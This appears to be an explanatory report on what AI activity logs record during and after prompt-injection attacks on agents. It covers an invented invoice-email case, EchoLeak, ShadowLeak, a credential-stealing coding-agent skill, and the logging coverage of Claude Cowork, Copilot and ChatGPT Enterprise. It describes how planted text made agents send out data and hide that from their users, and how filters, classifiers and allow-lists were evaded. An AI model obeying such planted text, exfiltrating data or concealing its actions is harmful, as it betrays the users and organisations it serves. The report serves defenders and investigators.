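# AI activity logs: what they show during an attack and what they show afterwards

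## What is an AI activity log, and what does prompt injection do to an agent?

An AI activity log records who used an AI system, what the system received, which tools it called and what came back. Organisations have long kept similar records of logins, emails and file access, which their security staff use to raise alarms and to investigate. AI agents have made AI activity logs more important. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can read data and take actions over several steps. It may search a mailbox, open a spreadsheet and send a message, all in response to one sentence from its user.

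Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. In a plain chatbot, it usually produces a bad answer, but in an agent, one successful injection can set off a chain of real actions. The security researcher Ariel Fogel described this shift in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

Definitions of an activity log differ on how much it must record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on how outsiders could oversee agents, defines activity logs as records of "certain inputs and outputs". Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for all inputs and outputs, including those of the filters and other program code around the model. The definitions differ mostly in whether the log must hold content (the text of prompts, documents, tool inputs and answers) as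 well as metadata (the time, user, tool name and outcome of an event). Many logs hold the metadata but little or none of the content.

### The agent loop and the places where logs are written

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out. One task runs roughly like this:

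1. An application sends the model the user's request, together with the operator's standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to one tool with the inputs filled in (for example, "search mail" with a date range).
3. The application, or a server belonging to the model's provider, runs the tool.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
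5. The model produces another tool call or a final answer, and the loop continues until it reaches an answer.

Commercial agents follow the same pattern. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the core of OpenAI's coding agent as a loop of this kind, with added strategies for managing the context, the text the model receives at each step. If the application shortens or rearranges the conversation, a log of everything it has gathered may differ from what it sent to the model in step 4. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators need the complete inputs to the model to re-run an incident.

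Every turn of the loop involves a transfer of text or data, and each transfer can be logged. These transfers can happen in five places.

- The application has the widest view, because it assembles the model's input and receives its output. The company running the agent can in principle record all of this, though *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that it may choose not to, out of respect for users' privacy.
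- The model provider receives every prompt and returns every output. Some tools also run on its side: Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search. For a client tool, the provider receives the result without observing the execution.
- The tool's own server, such as a mail server, records the requests that reach it. It can hold the recipient and time of a message, but normally has no record of the conversation that led to it.
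- The computer on which the agent works keeps its own records of programs started and files opened. These matter most for an agent that runs on the user's machine, as Codex CLI does according to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, points out that the effects of a tool call can spread past the tool to the operating system and whatever surrounds it.
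- Network equipment records which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data passed. Encryption usually keeps the data itself out of these records.

Matching log entries from several systems requires a shared identifier. If an agent sends email through an employee's account, the mail server's entry may look the same as one for an email the employee sent by hand. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore proposes that agents attach an identifier to their requests.

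An activity log has no entry for what happens inside the model between input and output. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, which a log can include, but Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the process that produced the action.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the hostile text into the system as a user, and indirect when the attacker hides it in material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, email or document. An indirect attack requires no account or other access to the system, only a way to put text where the agent is likely to read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems.

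In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was more serious. According to Ezell and colleagues, a malicious email containing hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

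A prompt injection works only if the planted text reaches the model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for assuming that it does, without checking whether an ordinary query would retrieve the malicious document from a large collection. The objection is fair for an agent that searches millions of pages, but much weaker for an assistant that opens every recent message in an inbox, since anyone who knows the address can send one.

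Once the text has arrived, the model has no reliable way to treat it only as data. A language model receives its entire input, including the operator's rules, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. David C contrasts this with databases, which were long vulnerable to a similar-looking attack called SQL injection. Programmers can send a database the command and the data separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far.

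Developers try to add a boundary by tagging each passage with its source (operator, user, the model's own earlier output, or tool result) and training models to give some sources more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how well the tags work inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied it to text that reads like a user's message but is tagged as a tool result. If the tags governed the model's internal representation, the classifier should have given a near-zero probability that this was user text. For one model, it gave a probability of 87.6% for user text and 9.3% for tool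 text.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the classifier measured more confusion. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured level of confusion to 70% at the highest.

Models don't follow every planted command. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain, fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in at most 2% of attempts, but one followed it in 26%. The researchers suspect that models have largely memorised familiar attacks, and cite work in which human testers who kept adapting their wording reached success rates close to 100%. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning a component that has real privileges and that an outsider can manipulate into using them on the outsider's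 behalf.

### An invented example: the invoice email

Maria Osei keeps the accounts for a small building firm. On a Friday morning she asks the firm's office assistant, an AI agent, to summarise the week's invoices. The assistant has permission to search and read her mail, open files in the finance folder and send messages. Two invoices have arrived by email, and one of the emails also contains a paragraph in white text on a white background, addressed to any AI assistant that reads it.

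The table below shows the session as a metadata-only log. The operation names follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a shared vocabulary for monitoring data from different products. A fuller log would also have an entry for each model call between these lines.

| Line | Time | Operation | Tool | Other metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | invoke_agent | – | agent office-assistant; user m.osei; conversation c-481 |
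| 2 | 09:14:04 | execute_tool | search_mail | call 01; no error |
| 3 | 09:14:07 | execute_tool | read_mail | call 02; no error |
| 4 | 09:14:09 | execute_tool | read_mail | call 03; no error |
| 5 | 09:14:14 | execute_tool | open_file | call 04; no error |
| 6 | 09:14:19 | execute_tool | send_mail | call 05; no error |
| 7 | 09:14:27 | chat | – | 6,310 tokens in; 142 tokens out |

Here are the same seven lines with their content.

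| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Request: summarise this week's invoices |
| 2 | Search: "invoice", last seven days. Result: two messages |
| 3 | Message from Harlow Timber: invoice for £1,840 |
| 4 | Message from Brightwater Supplies: invoice for £620. Below the signature, in white text: an instruction to send the supplier accounts file to a "records" address and to leave this out of the summary |
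| 5 | File: supplier-accounts.xlsx. Result: names and bank details of 41 suppliers |
| 6 | To: records@brightwater-audit.example. Attachment: supplier-accounts.xlsx. Result: sent |
| 7 | Answer: two invoices arrived this week, for a total of £2,460 |

Maria receives a correct summary and has no reason to suspect anything. Her login was genuine, no malicious program ran and the assistant used only tools it was allowed to, so conventional security software has little to detect.

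The metadata shows that the assistant opened a file and sent a message. It would look the same if Maria had asked for a summary and then told the assistant to send the supplier list to the firm's accountant. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists wrong tools, incorrect inputs and inappropriate sequences of calls among the causes of agent incidents, and recommends records that can distinguish them. The first table omits the inputs to open_file and send_mail, so a reader could not use it to distinguish these causes.

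When the log includes the content, anyone who reads the lines in order can see the attack. Line 4 is the injection point, the step at which the attacker's text entered the agent's context. Lines 5 and 6 show intent drift, which is when the agent's actions depart from what the user's request authorised. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the authorised calls as a sequence *u*₁, *u*₂, … and the attacker's calls as *a*₁, *a*₂, …; a real log mixes the two. Maria's session has three authorised steps, then two of the attacker's, then the authorised answer. A log like this, which lists an agent's observations and actions for one task in order, is called a trajectory log.

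Whether an organisation has the second table depends on its settings. An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which still had development status, recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier, but makes recording tool inputs and results opt-in. Under the conventions, software should not capture prompts and outputs by default either, because they are sensitive and often large. The conventions also allow software to shorten messages. In Maria's case, cutting the message at the signature would remove the one paragraph that explains everything else.

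### The two uses of a log

Real-time detection means recognising an attack early enough to stop or limit the harm. A detector has to determine whether the agent's next action serves the user or someone else. In Maria's session, the hidden text arrives at 09:14:09 and the file leaves at 09:14:19, which leaves ten seconds to detect the attack. Other attacks take longer. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel spoke of minutes or hours and called for monitoring that runs at the same speed as the agents.

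Real-time detection can work without a stored log. *Visibility into AI Agents* compares it to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message even if no one keeps the chat history. Because the filter must act immediately, it can catch only what its operators can recognise at the time. According to the paper, real-time monitoring is therefore best suited to clear rules, such as limits on permitted tools or spending.

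Post-incident analysis uses records to work out what happened, how it began and what was affected, once harm is known or suspected. It may take days or weeks, as long as the records still exist. The investigator also starts with a sign of harm, which the detector lacked. Yao and colleagues similarly define tracing attacks on agents as work that begins from a tool call already known to be anomalous. Suppose a supplier rings Maria three weeks later about a forged payment request quoting details that only her firm held. Someone can now search for messages that carried the supplier file, find line 6, and read backwards to line 4. The investigator can then warn the other 40 suppliers and check whether the Brightwater email reached any other inbox.

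If the firm had kept only metadata, line 6 would still show when the message was sent, and the mail server could probably supply the recipient. The reason for sending it would be missing, unless the original email was still in Maria's inbox and somebody thought to look for white text.

Many organisations use a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects their logs and runs alert rules over them. These rules often look for an indicator of compromise, a trace such as a known malicious file, address or login pattern. A SIEM could receive all seven of Maria's lines within seconds, but a rule that compares recipients with a list of known malicious addresses would not raise an alert. The metadata version of the lines contains no recipient, and the address in the content version had not yet been reported by anyone.

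Metadata can still help while an attacker is developing an attack. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an injection over several tries, and suggests watching for failed tool calls as a sign of those attempts. Even the metadata-only log can record errors, but Maria's session contains none because the attacker's message worked the first time it reached her.

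## Why does prompt injection leave so few of the usual signs of an attack?

Most security tools look for steps that intruders usually have to take, such as running a program, stealing a password or connecting to a machine they control. Prompt injection often lets an attacker skip these steps, because the agent already has access to the data and a way to send it. How much evidence remains depends on what the injected text makes the agent do and on whose computers the agent does it.

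### The traces of a conventional intrusion

Suppose a thief had wanted the supplier file from Maria's firm before the firm had an AI assistant. A common route would run like this:

1. Entry. The thief emails Maria a document that contains malicious code, and she opens it. The mail filter can compare the attachment with known malicious files, or open it on an isolated machine and observe what happens.
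2. Code execution. The document starts a program on Maria's computer. Endpoint monitoring, which is software that records the programs, files and connections on a computer, logs that a word processor has started a command shell. That rarely happens in ordinary office work.
3. Stolen credentials. The program copies Maria's saved passwords and the thief logs in as her. Login monitoring records the device and approximate location, and can raise an alert if she appears to log in from two countries within an hour.
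4. Movement. The thief uses her account to look for the finance folder on other machines. Their logs show her account connecting to servers it has never used before.
5. Removal of data. The program uploads the file to a server that the thief controls. Network monitoring records the destination and size of the upload, and data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks outgoing files for patterns such as bank account numbers.

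Intruders don't always leave all five traces. Someone who buys a stolen password can start at the third stage, and careful intruders prefer programs that are already on the machine. But defenders need to notice only one stage, and can then work out the others from the records.

### The invoice attack under the same tools

In the invoice example, hidden text in a supplier's email led Maria's assistant to send 41 suppliers' bank details to an outsider. The attack went straight from entry to removing data, without any of the three stages in between.

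The file scanner had only an invoice and a paragraph of English to examine, with no code. Some mail filters treat white text on a white background as a sign of spam. But legitimate newsletters also contain hidden text, often to control the inbox preview line, so a filter can't block every message that has it.

Endpoint monitoring records different things depending on where the assistant runs. If the vendor hosts it, Maria's computer shows a browser connected to the assistant's website. If it runs on her machine, the log shows an approved program opening a spreadsheet and sending an email, which is what the firm installed it to do. In the talk that Infosecurity Magazine covered, Ariel Fogel said that allow-lists had made some injections easier, because the commands the agent needed were already approved.

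The assistant used access that the firm had already granted, so there was no login event to examine. In a description of its own defences, Microsoft (2025) lists unintended actions with the user's credentials as a possible result of an injection. The resulting log entries can look like the user's own. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe the same problem with engineers' credentials in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, an account of how their company, Datadog, monitors its own agents.

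One email with a small spreadsheet attached is ordinary network traffic. If an outside provider hosts the firm's email, the message may travel from that provider to the recipient's without crossing the firm's network.

DLP software had the best chance of stopping the message. The attachment contained bank details, and the firm had never written to that address before. A rule that held all such messages for approval would have stopped this one. But an accounts office sends bank details to new contacts fairly often, so the firm might have set the rule to warn the sender instead of blocking the message. A warning would not have helped here, because no person was sending the message.

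An injection can also do harm without sending anything. Microsoft (2026), in guidance on detecting prompt abuse, describes a finance analyst who receives a link to a genuine news site. After a # sign, the link contains an instruction to summarise the article as highly negative. A browser doesn't send that part of a link to the website, so the website's logs would not contain the instruction. The analyst's AI summariser puts the full link into its prompt, and the analyst receives a slanted summary, though no program has run and no data has left.

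Microsoft names several of its products that could help here, including one that finds unapproved AI tools and one that records prompts and document access. The first could show the firm that the analyst used a summariser. To learn that the instruction reached the model, the firm would need the prompt record, which is an AI activity log. Microsoft wrote this scenario to explain its products, and it reports no test of how often they would catch such an attack.

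### EchoLeak: data sent through a trusted domain

Researchers at Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account. An outsider sends an employee an email. Later, the employee asks Copilot about an ordinary office topic, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The text injected through the email makes Copilot include an image in its answer, with sensitive details in the image's web address. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details out.

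Microsoft had built several controls against such attacks, and the researchers found a way past each one. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections, but the email read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, so the researchers sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which fetched the address on the researchers' server.

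A customer's own security tools had even less evidence of the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the email would pass standard mail security because it contained only text and no malware. The employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. The email also asked its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as a source. The outgoing request went to a Microsoft domain, which any company that uses Microsoft 365 contacts all day. A company that decrypts its web traffic and stores full addresses could in principle have found the outside server's address inside the request, but a log of domains alone would have contained only Microsoft's.

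Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711 in a public catalogue of security flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both ratings assume that the attacker needs no account and the victim does nothing unusual, so there is no suspicious login or click for a log to record.

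No real victims are known. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the flaw's public record, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Most customers would have had trouble confirming this from their own conventional logs.

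EchoLeak was also less novel than its publicity suggested. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on Aim's post, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. An advisory Microsoft has published since, *CVE-2026-42824*, describes another Copilot flaw in nearly identical terms. Microsoft had again fixed the flaw on its own side before telling customers.

### ShadowLeak: data sent from the provider's servers

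In EchoLeak, the data left through the employee's browser, so the customer at least had a machine to examine. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that left the customer without even that. Radware's researchers found it in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes gathering material for a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts.

The attack again began with an email, this time containing instructions that the sender could hide in tiny or white text. When the user asked the agent to research the day's emails, it read the instructions and took an employee's name and address from another message. It then encoded both in the URL of a web page on the researchers' server and opened the page.

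Radware states that the data left from OpenAI's own cloud, where a customer's web gateway, endpoint monitoring and browser policies could not observe it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* says, a little more cautiously, that the evidence "could be absent" from the user's browser and the company's endpoint records. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* attributes the description to Radware's researchers, so it isn't independent confirmation. Radware's claim is still convincing because it follows from how the product works. The agent's browsing tool runs on OpenAI's computers. If the mailbox is on Google's computers, the agent can read the mail and send the data out without using the customer's network.

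The researchers went through several rounds of failed attempts before finding wording that worked every time in repeated tests. An attacker could rehearse in the same way on their own account, so David C's suggestion of watching for failed tool calls would be of limited use. However, the final email told the agent to keep trying if the page failed to open, so a victim's session might still have contained some failures. OpenAI would have been the one able to record them.

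Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. As with EchoLeak, the published case is a demonstration by researchers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that it is not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

### Injections that end in an ordinary intrusion

In both of those attacks, the agent only had to read text and put it in a web address. An agent that can run commands gives an attacker more options, but using them leaves the kind of evidence that conventional tools collect. Coding agents are the clearest example, because they often run on a developer's own computer, where the credentials for the company's code and cloud services are also kept.

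Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) analyses Clawsights, a skill the researchers found in public circulation. A skill is a package of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. The stated purpose of Clawsights was to rank users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The skill's instructions told the agent to look up the developer's GitHub credential, which works like a password and may give access to private code, and to upload it with a usage report.

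The researchers redirected the upload to their own domain and ran the skill. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 identified the theft and refused. In later tests with Opus 4.7, it consistently ran the skill without identifying the theft, although the researchers warn against treating this as a fixed property of either version.

The researchers also built a more dangerous variant. Claude Code allows a skill to contain commands that run before the model receives the skill's text, for instance to fetch the latest changes to a project. The researchers moved the theft into these commands, so the credential left the machine before the model had read anything. The model then output a refusal to execute the skill. Mint Security tested the same feature and explains that the model receives only the output of such commands. Organisations can switch the feature off for most skills.

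For this variant, conventional tools provide better evidence than the AI log. A record of the model's inputs and outputs would show the model's refusal but not the theft, and Levine and colleagues warn that such records can miss commands that run beforehand. Endpoint monitoring could record the coding agent starting a shell, the shell reading a GitHub credential, and a connection to an unfamiliar domain. Datadog Security Labs recommends linking these events, and Datadog sells a product that does so. Linking them matters because developers routinely use the same programs for legitimate work. If the thief later used the credential from another computer, GitHub's records could also show its use from a new location, as in a conventional intrusion.

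The variant is arguably not prompt injection, since no text redirected the model. It is closer to ordinary malicious code that travels in a file meant for an agent. But the original Clawsights skill did work by instructing the model, and a model that followed those instructions also had to fetch the credential and upload it. The traces on the developer's machine would therefore be much the same.

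Other malicious skills are easier still to recognise. In the campaign described in Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, skills on a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent opened reverse shells, connections that let an outsider type commands on the victim's machine. Endpoint and network tools were checking for reverse shells long before AI agents existed.

Some injections end in an attack on a website or database. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) describe injected text that makes a model write a malicious script into a web page, or a database command that lists payment accounts. They argue that existing filters fail because they check what users type and trust what the AI system writes. All three work for Preamble, which has products and a patent in this area, and they acknowledge that few studies measure how often such attacks succeed in practice. Their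 examples suggest that existing checks could still help if defenders applied them to the model's output. Malicious scripts are a well-known kind of attack, and a database that logs its queries would have a copy of the command, so both would be much easier to recognise than hostile prose.

Injections on public websites can also leave familiar evidence. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. A notice with the same title by the security company Gurucul (2026) lists domains as indicators of compromise. An organisation could search its network logs for these domains, but it would find only visits that passed through its own network to sites someone had already reported.

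The same limit applies to code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs hid a disguised program in an email to Manus, an AI agent connected to Gmail. The agent decoded the program and ran it. Unexpected code is a classic warning sign, but this code ran on a server behind the agent, not on the user's computer. Manus warned the user only after the code had run. The flaw has since been patched.

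### Which injections leave conventional signs

Prompt injection does leave conventional signs of an attack when it makes the agent do something unusual for the organisation, but those signs help only if the organisation monitors the place where they appear.

| What the agent does | Conventional sign | Who could observe it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a slanted or incomplete answer | None | Nobody | The news summary |
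| Sends data with an approved tool | Weak: a new recipient, sensitive contents | The organisation, if it checks outgoing messages | The invoice email |
| Sends data through a trusted service | Weak: an outside address within a permitted request | The organisation, if it decrypts traffic and keeps full addresses | EchoLeak |
| Sends data from the provider's servers | An unfamiliar domain | The provider | ShadowLeak |
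| Runs code on a remote server | An unexpected process | Whoever runs the server | Manus |
| Runs commands on the organisation's machine | New processes, credential access, an unfamiliar domain | The organisation | Clawsights |

Attackers can to some extent choose which traces they leave. An attacker who only wants data that an agent can already read and send has little reason to run code and risk an endpoint alert. Gaining lasting control of a machine, or credentials to use elsewhere, requires actions that conventional security tools were built to detect.

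Even a good conventional alert may lead investigators to suspect the wrong culprit. A record of the Clawsights upload would show that a program on the developer's machine sent a credential to an unfamiliar domain, so an investigator could reasonably suspect ordinary malware or the developer. Levine and colleagues found a similar omission in their own application logs, which could contain an agent's final request without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it.

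## What do the logs of current AI products record, and what do they leave out?

Most AI products for organisations can record who used an agent, when they used it and which tools ran. They may also record the text the agent read, depending on the product, subscription, settings and sometimes the device on which the session began. Vendors change this coverage every few months, so the descriptions below include dates.

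### Claude Cowork's event stream

Anthropic describes the records of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in unusual detail, and changed them several times during 2026. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide by a seller of AI security tools, explains that Cowork runs code, browses the web and works on files in folders the user connects. It can also run scheduled tasks with nobody present.

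Cowork can send a live stream of events to a collector, a server that the customer runs and that can pass the events on to SIEM. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, in its November 2026 version, offers this to customers on Team and Enterprise plans. Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters the collector's address, so a firm that never does this has no stream to examine after an attack. The main events are:

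- a prompt event, when the user submits a request
- a request event for each call to the model, with the model's name, token counts, estimated cost and duration
- a decision event, which records whether the user approved a tool call, the user rejected it or existing permissions allowed it
- a result event, when a tool finishes, with the outcome and execution time
- a response event, when the model produces text.

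In one mode, a classifier makes many of the permission decisions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's reference page from the same month, the decision event records whether the classifier allowed the call, blocked it or failed to decide. If the classifier fails, Cowork denies the call. An investigator who found an "allow" beside a harmful action would know that an automatic check had let it through.

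By default, these events contain metadata only. To add content, an administrator has to deploy a setting to each employee's device. The setting lists what to include, such as prompts, the model's responses or tool details. Tool details include the inputs to each tool, such as commands, file paths and web addresses. However, some older versions of the desktop app send content if nobody has configured the setting. A firm whose computers run different versions could therefore have content for some employees and not for others, without having chosen this. Harmonic Security said in September 2026 that Anthropic's pages described the default in two different ways.

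The setting works for sessions that start in the desktop app, including those that then run in the cloud. Sessions that start on the web or on a phone, and scheduled tasks in the cloud, send only metadata, whatever the administrator chooses. The omission matters most for scheduled tasks because no employee is watching the session. Harmonic Security warns that an injection in a data source could act silently every time such a task runs.

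Even with content capture on, Cowork's stream leaves out the content of tool results. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, which compares the company's different records as of November 2026, lists only metadata for them, such as size and success. When an agent reads an email, the email is a tool result. If Maria's assistant had been Cowork, the stream could have included her request and the address to which the assistant sent the supplier file, but not the email with the hidden paragraph.

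All events that follow from one user prompt share an identifier called prompt.id. An investigator could use it to collect Maria's request, the two emails, the spreadsheet and the outgoing message in one search. But prompt.id doesn't separate her instructions from the attacker's. The attacker's text arrived in a tool result, so the message to the "records" address would have the same prompt.id as Maria's harmless request.

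Events also have sequence numbers, but the numbering restarts when a paused session resumes. Anthropic advises customers to sort events by time and use the sequence number only when timestamps match. An investigator who sorted a resumed session by number alone could put the outgoing message before the email that caused it.

The default stream may contain even less than the metadata table in the invoice example. Agents often reach mailboxes and other outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools. Anthropic says the names of MCP servers and their tools are logged only when content capture is on. If the firm had connected Maria's mailbox this way, the default stream might show that two tools ran successfully at 09:14:09 and 09:14:19, but not that the first read an email and the second sent one.

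### Cowork's transcripts

Anthropic also offers Enterprise customers an audit log and the Compliance API. The audit log covers events such as logins, membership changes, file uploads and the creation of chats. According to Anthropic's September 2026 description, an export of the log covers the past 180 days and leaves out the titles and content of chats. The Compliance API lets a customer's software fetch records from Anthropic, including the content of conversations.

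In March 2026, neither covered Cowork. Anthropic's help page at the time told customers who needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. Cowork stored its conversation history on users' computers. A firm that suspected an injection would have had to rely on the event stream, if it had switched that on, and whatever remained on the employee's machine.

Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta version that provided transcripts for Cowork and for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The beta left out coding sessions on the web, through the Claude Platform (Anthropic's service for developers), and on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Harmonic Security dates general availability to 26 August and notes that the audit log export still had no Cowork events in mid-September. Harmonic Security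 also listed Anthropic's assistant for Slack as uncovered. By November, Anthropic had added that assistant, but not the coding sessions that the beta left out.

A transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's answers, the tool calls and the text of the tool results. For Maria's session, it would include the hidden paragraph as ordinary text, because the white colouring affects only how a mail program displays it. New messages typically appear in the Compliance API within minutes, probably too late to have stopped the supplier file from leaving.

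Transcripts also have gaps that could hide an injection. By default, the API cuts each tool input and each text entry in a tool result at 10,000 bytes, roughly 10,000 characters of English, so an attacker's paragraph at the end of a long email thread could be cut off. The API marks the text as shortened, and the customer can request up to about a megabyte. Images and PDFs appear only as placeholders. If the assistant had received the Brightwater invoice as a PDF with the instruction inside it, the investigator would have needed the original file.

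Transcripts leave out the system prompt, the model's intermediate reasoning and the tool definitions. They can include the text of a skill, but they don't distinguish it from text the user wrote. An investigator could therefore mistake the instructions in a malicious skill such as Clawsights for text the user typed.

Anthropic builds the transcript of a session on a user's machine from the requests that reach its servers. The transcript therefore leaves out anything that happens only on the machine, such as the theft in the more dangerous variant of Clawsights.

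Anthropic keeps transcripts of on-device sessions for six years by default, but only from the time the customer enables the Compliance API. Anthropic's training course for administrators, as of November 2026, warns that customers can't fill in earlier gaps. Customers can set a different retention period, but those who use the settings for US health-privacy law get 30 days at most. The record of each call to the model expires separately, so a long session loses its beginning first. If the injection happened early in the session, the evidence of its source can expire while the later actions are still on record.

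### Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records

Microsoft creates audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot automatically if the organisation has auditing enabled. According to Microsoft's February 2026 documentation, a record includes the user, the time, the application and the files, emails or other resources that Copilot accessed. It gives each resource's identifier and can include its name, its sensitivity label and whether Copilot read or changed it. The prompt and response appear only as identifiers. One sample record in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* has a document name and two message identifiers, but no text from the conversation.

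Soto explains in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that Microsoft deliberately leaves the text of prompts and responses out of the log. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect large amounts of it from the log. To read the text, investigators have to use Microsoft's eDiscovery tool, which organisations normally use for legal searches. This requires extra permissions and several steps, so the text is available for an investigation but less convenient to use for alerts.

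For the invoice attack, Copilot's default record would be more informative than Cowork's in one respect, because it could identify the supplier spreadsheet and both emails. An investigator could then read the emails in Maria's mailbox if nobody had deleted them. The record would not show what Maria had asked for, so the investigator could not tell from it whether she had wanted the spreadsheet opened.

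The February 2026 documentation also describes a field that marks each resource in which Microsoft detected a "cross prompt injection attack", its term for indirect prompt injection. The November 2025 version did not list this field. A positive value would show an investigator where the injection entered, but a negative value is weaker evidence because the detector can miss attacks, as Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email.

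### The missing file names of 2025

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes gave him information from a file without the audit log showing the access. His account, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, says he found the problem by accident while testing a feature that relied on the log. He then found that a user could deliberately cause the omission for any file, and he reported it to Microsoft. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

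Korman describes the resulting log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* explains more specifically that the interaction still produced an audit event, but without the name of the file. An organisation could therefore tell that an employee had used Copilot, but not which document they had read with it. Someone planning to leave for a competitor could have read confidential files this way without leaving the evidence their employer would later search for.

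Microsoft told Korman that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from the next day. Office 365 for IT Pros then repeated the test and found the file details in the record. But the fix only applies to new records, so if a Copilot record from before 18 August 2025 names no file, an investigator can't conclude that Copilot opened no files.

Microsoft did not issue a CVE number for the flaw. According to messages Korman quotes, the company first said it gives CVE numbers to fixes that require customers to act, and this one was automatic. It then added that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this followed Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy. He writes that Microsoft told him on a call on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the problem.

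He argues that customers needed to know because many rely on the log for investigations, lawsuits or compliance with health-data rules. This seems right, though Microsoft's side of the dispute comes only from his account. Customers had nothing to install, but they had to decide how far to trust their old records. Microsoft had published a CVE for EchoLeak, another flaw with an automatic fix. EchoLeak scored in the critical range, so a severity rule can explain the different treatment. But customers can't tell from a severity rating whether a flaw has made past evidence unreliable.

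### ChatGPT Enterprise and agents that companies build themselves

OpenAI provides compliance logs for ChatGPT Enterprise. An update of 11 December 2025 to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes log files that nobody can alter once they are created. Each file covers a period of time and is available within minutes. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, an undated guide to a connector that copies these files, lists separate logs for conversation messages, the Codex coding agent, custom agents, apps and sign-ins. The list doesn't show how much of each tool's input and output the logs contain.

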